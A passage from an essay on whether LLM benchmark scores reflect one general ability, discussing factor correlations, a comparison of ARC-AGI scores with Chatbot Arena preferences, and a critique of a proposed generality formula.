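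Adding more tests of unfamiliar problems would help show whether they fall on the same factor as tests of knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes the high correlations among standard benchmarks as a sign that they measure the same thing, and proposes more basic cognitive tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The models that did better on the puzzles weren't always the ones users preferred. This suggests more than one factor, though user preference is a questionable measure of intelligence.

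Dhar and colleagues prefer to drop the hidden ability. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks, and say that supposing "intelligence" explains this performance adds nothing. The definition works well, but their formula for how evenly a model succeeds across levels of difficulty works less well. It divides 1 by the spread of the difficulties at which the model succeeds, so a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets a much lower generality score than one that solves everything only up to difficulty 1.

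An average over known tasks is also a poor guide to other tasks, unless we have some reason to expect success on one task to go with success on another. The 77 percent that Zhu could predict from other benchmarks gives us such a reason, whether the cause is one ability, many overlapping ones or size alone. This pattern may not hold for a task very unlike the twelve in that study, and knowing the cause would help us judge how far to trust it.
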